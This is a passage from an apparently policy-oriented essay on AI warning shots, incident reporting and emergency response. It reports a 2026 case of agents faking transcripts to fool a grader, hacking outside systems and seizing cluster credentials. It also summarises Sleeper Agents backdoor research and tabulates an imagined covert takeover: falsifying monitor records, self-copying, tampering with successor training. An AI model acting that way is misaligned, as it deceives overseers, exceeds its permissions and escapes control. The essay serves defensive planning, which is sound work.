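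The July 2026 incident can't settle this argument, because the agents were trying to fool a grader and put little effort into hiding from people. It is good evidence that reckless agents will fail visibly before they become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about patient agents that want to avoid human attention.

### Was July 2026 the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, isn't sure people will get another warning as clear before it is too late. Writing for herself and not for METR, she said that compared with the cheating the public knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks such a takeover would begin with AI systems gaining control of the company that built them.

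In August, Cotra thought that within about six months the most capable agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a developer. They could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to detect the operation, while the company gave AI agents more and more of its work. Her six-month forecast was about the ability to hide such an operation, not about a takeover.

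Nobody can measure how far the incident was from a takeover, so "halfway" is a judgment about the trend. The six months end around late February 2027, and events haven't yet tested the forecast.

Cotra's argument about concealment is stronger because it relies on what agents have already done. The July agents falsified transcripts to fool a grader, and future agents could do the same to fool people. Developers might also fix the visible problem without finding its cause.

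People also learned about the July agents partly because the agents crashed Artifactory and attacked a company that had its own defenders. A group of agents that did neither might have operated for longer.

However, OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in evaluations it previously left unmonitored. Better monitoring raises *d* in the formula above, and better concealment lowers it. Whether July 2026 was the last clear warning depends largely on whether monitoring or concealment improves faster, and no public data shows this yet.

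### Would anyone act on a warning?

People may notice a warning without acting on it effectively. Suppose again that there are nine near misses per catastrophe and that people notice one in five of the near misses. If every noticed warning leads to effective action, the chance that a catastrophe comes before any such action is 36%. If only half do, the chance rises to about 53%.

The term "warning shot" can obscure this difference. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the term is circular in practice, because people apply it only to events that convince them. They can then discount each real failure and wait indefinitely for a warning shot.

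*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* takes a more useful approach by listing the conditions an event must meet to bring about an effective response. The table applies these conditions to the July 2026 incident.

| Condition | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| Leaves time to act | Probably, though Cotra's forecast suggests there may not be much |
| Makes a strong impression | Weakly outside the field, since nobody was hurt |
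| Happens suddenly | Partly; the intrusion took days, but the main details emerged over five weeks |
| Surprises people | Partly; its scale surprised Cotra, while some other specialists said they had expected it |
| People attribute it to AI | Yes; OpenAI confirmed it |
| Turns people against further AI development | Partly; OpenAI paused some training but still planned to build more capable models |
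| A response is ready | Yes for reporting, since legislators could return to earlier drafts of their laws |

How strong an impression an incident makes may depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the technical skill involved. *Warning Shots* compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then stopped its pipeline. The hackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers waited in line for gasoline and the White House became involved. By this standard, a technically alarming attack on a website for AI researchers would have a limited effect on the public.

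The framework assumes that an effective response restricts AI development, the policy its authors already favor. Someone who thinks better sandboxes and monitoring would be enough could count OpenAI's changes as a success.

Early reactions were mixed. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) whether the incident would finally lead to safety regulation. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", though in 2023 he had dismissed a public letter calling for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that he was in Washington during the same period to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. By early December, legislators had proposed wider reporting duties but had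 not enacted them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect warnings to change little. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that the mere possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, which scientists never confirmed or ruled out, should have been enough to end the riskiest virus research. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unrestricted. They also expect any survivable AI disaster to come from a fairly unintelligent system, so companies could argue that the solution is a smarter system.

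COVID-19 is a difficult case to learn from because people still disagree about its origin. Investigators could establish the cause of the Three Mile Island accident, and American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months. They had a strong motive, since another accident at any plant could have threatened the whole industry. Frontier developers share some of that motive, but they also compete to release better models, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers.

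A warning is also more likely to lead to action if someone has already prepared a response. Yudkowsky and Soares cite what the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. People who want a different response to an AI disaster would need to draft it and find support for it beforehand.

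### Getting more from a single event

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described two ways organizations can learn from events that rarely or never happen. An organization can record more details of a single event and ask people with different interests to interpret it. It can also simulate experience by studying near misses and imagining events that could have happened.

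NASA learned a great deal from one fire, which killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky coolant line. They also found that pure oxygen and flammable materials had made the fire worse, and that the crew couldn't open the hatch without first releasing the cabin pressure. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

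Yudkowsky and Soares use the fire to contrast AI developers with NASA's engineers, who understood every component of the spacecraft. Developers train a model without knowing how most of it works, and when it misbehaves, they retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

This is a serious limitation, but developers have an advantage that NASA did not, because they can rerun a model under altered conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A single incident can then produce hundreds of informative variations. Because these all come from the same model, they are better evidence about why that model failed than about what a different one would do.

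March and his colleagues warned that people can interpret the same near miss in opposite ways. After two planes narrowly avoid each other, one person concludes that collisions are likely, and another that pilots are good at avoiding them. Different interpretations are useful during an inquiry because they suggest different things to check, but they become a problem if an organization adopts the most comfortable one. An investigator can reduce this risk by asking what would have happened if one lucky circumstance had been different. On July 12, 2026, for example, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons. Anyone who finds the incident reassuring should have to explain how the attack would have ended if those agents had kept running.

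### Causing failures on purpose

Developers can also try to produce a failure in a safe setting before it happens elsewhere. Testing under conditions that make the failure more likely greatly reduces the number of runs they need to see it. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary runs, but testers find conditions that raise its rate to 1 in 100. They then have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 300 runs.

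*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to bring out bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they hid the behavior better.

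Developers learned from this experiment, rather than from an accident, that safety training can make a model look safe without making it safe. But the researchers had introduced the behavior themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it, or whether it would then be as hard to remove.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that such experiments could prevent a catastrophe only if researchers predicted every dangerous problem, reproduced each one in a weaker system, and found solutions that still work in the stronger one. He doubts that they can do all of this. His standard is appropriate for someone who wants to rely on experiments alone, but an experiment that reveals one unexpected problem is still worth running.

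The results also depend heavily on the test conditions. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. A developer that tested only the product version might have concluded that the model was fairly safe, even though its own researchers were running the same model without those protections. A test report should therefore state the conditions as precisely as the failure rate, and developers should test a model in every setting where they use it.

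No laboratory test can fully reproduce an opportunity to take over, because a capable model may recognize a fake opportunity and a real one would be too dangerous to test. Developers can test the earlier steps, such as whether a model leaves messages for other agents or alters its logs, and stop the experiment there.

### Imagined accidents

Developers can study the steps that nobody can test safely by writing about an accident as if it had already happened. A useful account starts from a real near miss, changes a few circumstances and describes the consequences in enough detail that a critic can object to a particular step.

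The table outlines an invented accident based on the events of July 2026. Agents again build a message board, but this time they are trying to avoid human attention.

| Step in the imagined accident | Has something similar happened? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate through a shared system | Yes, from May 2026 | Unexplained files or folder names that several unrelated tasks read |
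| They leave outside companies alone, so no victim raises an alarm | No | Nothing outside the developer; only its own checks would help |
| They gain administrator control of a research cluster | Yes, on July 19 | Unusual requests involving identities and credentials, which is what alerted OpenAI |
| They falsify the records that monitors read | In part, through false commands in transcripts | Differences between the transcripts and independent network records |
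| They start extra copies of themselves | No known case | Computing use that matches no scheduled job |
| They alter the training of the next model | No known case | Changes to training data or code that no employee can account for |

Half of these steps have already happened, at least in part, which makes the rest more plausible. The second step is the most useful to imagine. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved, but in this scenario nobody outside OpenAI would have a reason to look. A developer could prepare for this now by regularly comparing its computing use with its list of scheduled jobs.

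People tend to imagine accidents like those they already know. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because French commanders calculated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940, the Germans got through faster, and France fell within weeks. According to *Irretrievability*, some French war games had suggested that such an attack might work, but commanders ignored the results.

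Someone had imagined the right disaster, but it made no difference. Invented accidents are easy to dismiss because nobody can prove they would happen, and a developer can't prepare for every story its staff might write. It can prepare for those in which several steps have already occurred or one simple check would expose the agents. The people who wrote a story shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. A separate team could look for a step that would fail, and if it can't find one, the developer should add a safeguard or explain in writing why it won't add one.

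## How should reporting work during and after a catastrophe?

Ordinary incident reporting depends on a developer that still functions, knows that its own system caused the harm, and has days to find out why. In a catastrophe, all three conditions may fail. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke deep into Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, but OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to them until July 20. A 15-day reporting period starting that day would have ended on August 4.

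If the agents had been cutting off electricity to cities instead of copying code, a report on August 4 would have been useless as a warning. The developer's staff might have lost their email and login systems, or stopped trusting them because the agents had access. Stopping one group of agents might not have ended the danger, since many copies of a model run at once and models that share training methods may share a fault. The first emergency report therefore has to help people prevent the next failure, even if nobody can explain the current one yet.

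Reporting cannot help in some disasters. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes disasters where people could regain control, though with extreme losses, from those where they never could. Only the recoverable cases need a response plan. For the others, Gruetzemacher recommends preparing in advance to make recovery possible, for example with physical switches that let people shut down power plants without software.

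### Before: contacts, severity levels and drills

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country to report dangerous outbreaks, require each country to name an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any hour. Frontier developers, government agencies and the cloud companies that rent out computing power could name duty officers in the same way. They should keep a printed list of phone numbers, and they should agree on passphrases because an AI system can imitate a colleague's voice. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by a humanitarian worker, raises the same problem for governments and asks who would keep communication channels open if the normal ones were compromised.

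In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write response playbooks, test how staff escalate a problem, and get to know outside parties before they need them. It also suggests building on the people and procedures that institutions already use for other emergencies. Two days later, the Forum presented similar advice at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The Forum also said there that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. Its members could warn each other through the Forum, but another organization would have to run the emergency line to governments.

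The people on the contact list also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalation. Without a shared scale, one company's "severe" could be another's "moderate", and an official who received both reports might send help to the wrong company.

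The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale with five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed signs of loss of control in research, testing or everyday use. The institute's later interview with the scale's creators, *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”*, explains that the levels should help policymakers identify when to pause and intervene. For that to work in an emergency, each level has to come with an action, because a description of the danger alone leaves people to argue about what to do next.

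Drills can show whether these reporting arrangements work. RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in which participants play the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. AI companies rehearse too, though perhaps more for the political reaction to a catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack. Their planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment.

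A more useful drill would test the response itself. The organizers could disable the company's chat system without notice, give staff a report that misidentifies the model responsible, and time how long they take to reach an outside contact and stop every agent. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its runs on July 19, which could serve as a benchmark for future drills. Public health agencies already practice across borders. In Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise cited by Qiao and colleagues, WHO and several countries tested how they would share information and mobilize staff during an outbreak.

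### Evidence that survives the failure

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The plane landed safely, but its cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event, so investigators never heard what happened in the cockpit.

AI logs face this risk and a worse one, because the agent under investigation may be able to delete them. A developer could continuously send copies to an outside custodian over a one-way data link. The custodian would use storage that allows new records but no changes to old ones. Neither an agent that took over the developer's network nor an executive who feared a lawsuit could then erase the copies.

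Several copies help only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of three copies has a 10% chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if one administrator account can delete all three, and an agent has a 10% chance of taking over that account, the chance is at least 10%.

The model's weights are a harder case, since a thief could steal any additional copy. The developer could keep a sealed copy and give the custodian only its hash, a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could then use the hash to check whether they had the right model. The hash can't restore a destroyed file, though, so the sealed copy has to be somewhere the developer's network can't reach.

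### The first hours: report before anyone knows the cause

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October.

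The convention covers accidents that could spread significant radiation to another country. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk what happened, where and when, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then share what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather, and send updates. The cause may be "assumed or established", so a government can't stay silent because its investigation is unfinished.

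The convention's main achievement is a permanent network of contacts and an agreed list of what to tell them, but it can't force a government to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

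The International Health Regulations are stricter. A major revision took effect in 2007, and governments have amended them since. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event could become an international emergency. Countries must report even a single case of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

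| Event | What happened under the Regulations |
|---|---|
| New H1N1 flu, 2009 | The United States notified WHO on April 18, three days after identifying its first case. WHO declared an emergency a week later. |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Guinea reported the outbreak in March. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8. |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | WHO's staff found a notice on a Wuhan government website on December 31 and asked China about it the next day. China replied on January 3. |
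| Omicron variant, 2021 | South Africa reported the variant on November 24. Within two days, several countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. |

Fast notification worked in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the report arrived but the international response lagged for months. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a reporting mandate doesn't create the capacity to respond. WHO's power to question governments helped in 2019, because it didn't have to wait for China to report COVID-19. Omicron may be the most worrying case for AI, because other governments punished South Africa with travel bans after it reported the variant quickly and openly. A developer that expects regulators to shut down its whole business after an early warning will hesitate to send one.

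Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adapt the "always notify" list to AI. They require immediate escalation of three events, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone copies out a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. They argue that escalating this early is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that a model gave someone instructions for a weapon without ever learning what the person did with them.

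Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents and variations of them. It worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. It rated a case of misalignment by an autonomous agent as only an "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, not international coordination. That rating may have been right for the case they chose, but it shows that the result depends heavily on how someone defines "loss of control".

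An emergency notice can be much shorter than an ordinary first report. This one is invented:

> Notice 1, 14:40 UTC. Since about 13:00, AI agents have been changing administrator passwords at two electricity companies. They may be ours, but we have not confirmed this. They enter through a remote-access program that many utilities use. Disconnect it now. We have stopped all our agents that had internet access. Call our duty officer on the number in the printed list. We will send the next notice at 16:00.

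A developer should notify the victims, the government and other developers at the same time. A victim or cloud company should also be able to send the first notice without knowing whose agents are responsible. The agency that receives it could then ask every developer to check its systems and reply within an hour.

One author's early draft, posted online in August 2026 to invite criticism, proposes a timetable for the first 72 hours. In the first six hours, the developer preserves logs and model versions, pauses access where possible, and records what it observed separately from what it thinks happened. An outside evaluator starts checking the evidence later that day. On the second day, more experts assess the danger, and officials decide on measures such as halting access or warning other laboratories. By the third day, the public should know whether access has stopped and who is investigating.

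The draft sensibly separates the experts who diagnose the problem from the officials who decide which losses society should accept. But its warnings to other developers would come too late in an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. Those developers need a warning in the first hour, even if it later proves wrong.

### Who can stop the other copies?

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

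China grounded its 737 MAX planes the next day, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA followed on March 13, citing new evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Nobody had established all of this when China acted. Regulators could act quickly because they knew which planes were the same type and had the legal power to ground them.

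AI has no agreed definition of "the same type". The closer a system is to the one that failed, the stronger the first measure should be:

| Related system | Reasonable first step |
|---|---|
| Other copies of the same model | Stop all agents with access to outside systems; keep only uses that people urgently need and can supervise |
| Other models from the same training run | Cut internet access and search the logs for similar behavior |
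| Other developers' models that use the same software or supplier | Check the shared component and report back within hours |
| Copies of a model that anyone can download | Publish signs of the failure and ways to block it, since nobody can switch off every copy |

Any on-call engineer should be able to stop the developer's own agents without asking permission. A government official would have to order other companies to pause theirs. Ideally, cloud companies would help by cutting off computing power if a developer doesn't respond. The order should expire after a few days unless someone independent of the official extends it.

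Gruetzemacher argues that the right kind of pause depends on whether the system is working against people. An accident can stop once something breaks the link that spreads it, so automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash are suitable. An adversarial system will adapt, so people need a planned series of increasingly strong measures and the authority to use them. The table simplifies Gruetzemacher's three proposed levels of response.

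| Level | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of a country's network | Shutdown of networks and computing, international coordination |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

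The distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply in the first hours. In July 2026, outside investigators needed several days with the transcripts to describe what the agents were trying to do. So the first step in both cases should be an automatic pause that doesn't depend on the agents' motive.

Shutting down a power grid could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so the highest level makes sense only against a threat to human survival. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing society for the shutdown, for instance by protecting supplies of food and medicine. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the harm will be manageable.

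### Days and weeks: bulletins, testimony and outside checks

Once the immediate danger is under control, the investigating body should publish numbered bulletins at fixed times, even when there is little to report. Each should mark uncertain facts and corrections, as an ordinary report does. Without these bulletins, a hospital that has switched off its AI tools can't know whether it's safe to turn them back on.

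Chernobyl shows why outsiders need to check the first explanation. In August 1986, Soviet experts presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. The IAEA's safety advisers relied on it and mainly blamed the operators, and in 1987 a Soviet court convicted six plant officials. In 1992, with more information, the advisers revised their report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Its control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Engineers elsewhere who accepted the first account might have concluded that disciplined staff were enough to keep the same type of reactor safe.

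Operators who fear prison are unlikely to volunteer details that would correct a mistaken account of what happened. Investigators should be able to offer them use immunity, which prevents a witness's statement from being used to prosecute them but doesn't protect the facts behind it. The immunity shouldn't cover lying or destroying evidence. Offering even this much protection would be politically difficult after a disaster that killed many people, so legislators should write the rule beforehand.

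Outside experts also have to check that the danger is over. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on other devices and return when people reconnect the network. The developer can't rule this out alone, because it can't search other companies' computers, and it has a commercial reason to declare success. The outside experts should have security clearances and signed agreements before an emergency, or lawyers could spend the first week negotiating access.

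### Restarting, and fixing more than the last accident

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Before airlines could fly passengers again, they had to install software that compared two sensors, train pilots in a simulator, and test each plane in flight. Other regulators reviewed the changes themselves and didn't all lift their bans at the same time.

Before restarting a model, a developer should have to show that it can reproduce the failure and that the repaired model no longer fails in the same conditions. If nobody can find the cause, the developer should have to show that independent safeguards would stop the same behavior. The model could then return in stages, first without internet access and later with limited tools. Recovery continues after the model is shut down, since a contained model may leave behind stolen passwords that still work. Gomez and colleagues separately assess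 whether people have contained the system, regained control, repaired the technical damage and repaired the damage to society.

In December 2020, the US Congress reformed how the FAA approves new aircraft designs. In 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines plane because workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and somebody had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The design reforms were worthwhile, but they did little to address this weakness in how Boeing built its planes.

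After an agent escapes through a package store, a good law would require developers to prove that agents can't reach outside systems by any route, that someone will notice if they do, and that staff can stop them. Developers would then have to test routes that no agent has used yet, which detailed rules for package stores would not require.

Lawmakers may not have time to write such a law after a disaster. According to Curi, AI companies want to shape the policies that American leaders will turn to after the first catastrophic event. That is a legitimate use of their expertise, but lawmakers should also have drafts from people whose income doesn't depend on a quick restart.

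### False alarms and needless shutdowns

An emergency system that reacts before anyone knows the cause will sometimes be wrong. A pause is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent in a real emergency, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-day pause costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion in damage if the alarm were real. The pause is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the chance were just above 1%, pausing would be worthwhile even though almost 99 of every 100 pauses would be unnecessary.

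People might stop tolerating the alarms long before the hundredth. Staff could start with a cheaper measure than a full pause, such as cutting the agents' internet access. If that cost $10 million and prevented $8 billion in damage, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage was above 1 in 800. Staff could then use the time to find out whether they needed a full pause.

Badly designed circuit breakers can also make a crisis worse. On January 4, 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for the day after a 7% fall. The rule halted trading twice in its first four days, and many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. Regulators then suspended it. An AI system that could predict a pause might also rush to act before it, so drills should test the trigger as well as the shutdown.

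### Secrecy between rival states

A government may not want to tell a rival that it has lost control of a powerful model. The rival might copy the model, exploit the confusion or mistake the model's activity for a deliberate attack. But the risk of that mistake is also a reason to notify the rival, since an explanation could prevent retaliation. The notice could list the affected networks, explain how to block the model's agents, and state that nobody ordered the attack, all without describing the model.

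The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, with talks on AI risks due in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit both countries to a "bilateral communication channel" but don't define an incident. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

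A channel between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routine test calls between technical staff might make the AI channel more dependable, because their superiors would have less political reason to refuse those calls.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

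France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and when it ended almost two years later, a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent. A power to shut down AI systems could also outlast the danger, and a government could use it against a company it disliked or a service its critics relied on.

This is a good argument for limiting the power in advance. The law could define the events that allow a pause, require a judge to review the pause within days, and end it automatically unless legislators vote to extend it. Officials should also have to publish their reasons, with only the dangerous technical details removed. Without such a law, officials would probably improvise in an emergency, using powers that were meant for other purposes and have fewer limits.

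### What exists in December 2026

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| Fast notification | California requires notice within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger, and New York will from January 2027. Neither duty covers every loss of control. |
| Severity levels | Several proposals, but no common scale |
| Evidence stored with an outside custodian | No publicly known standing arrangement |
| Drills | OpenAI and RAND run exercises; joint exercises between countries are rare |
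| Warnings between developers | Six companies share information voluntarily |
| Power to pause models | The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU. California's AB 1 would allow emergency orders, and a bill in Congress would require a kill switch. |
| Channel between the United States and China | Agreed, but still described as planned in November |

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that around 40% had relatively stable arrangements for responding to and recovering from AI incidents. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. These figures come from public documents, so they may miss secret plans and include plans that nobody has tested.

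China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents since February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) still calls China's preparedness measures underdeveloped, and recommends that regulators require developers to commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

In the United States, proposals for handling AI emergencies predate frontier AI laws. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested ways for the federal government to prepare, borrowing from counterterrorism and pandemic planning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) later called the government's AI Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" and found that it left open questions about who had the authority to act. According to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

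Developers can exchange duty officers' numbers, deposit logs with an outside custodian or hold a joint drill without waiting for that plan. But the power to pause another company's models requires a law, and drills could show legislators how quickly officials would need to use it.
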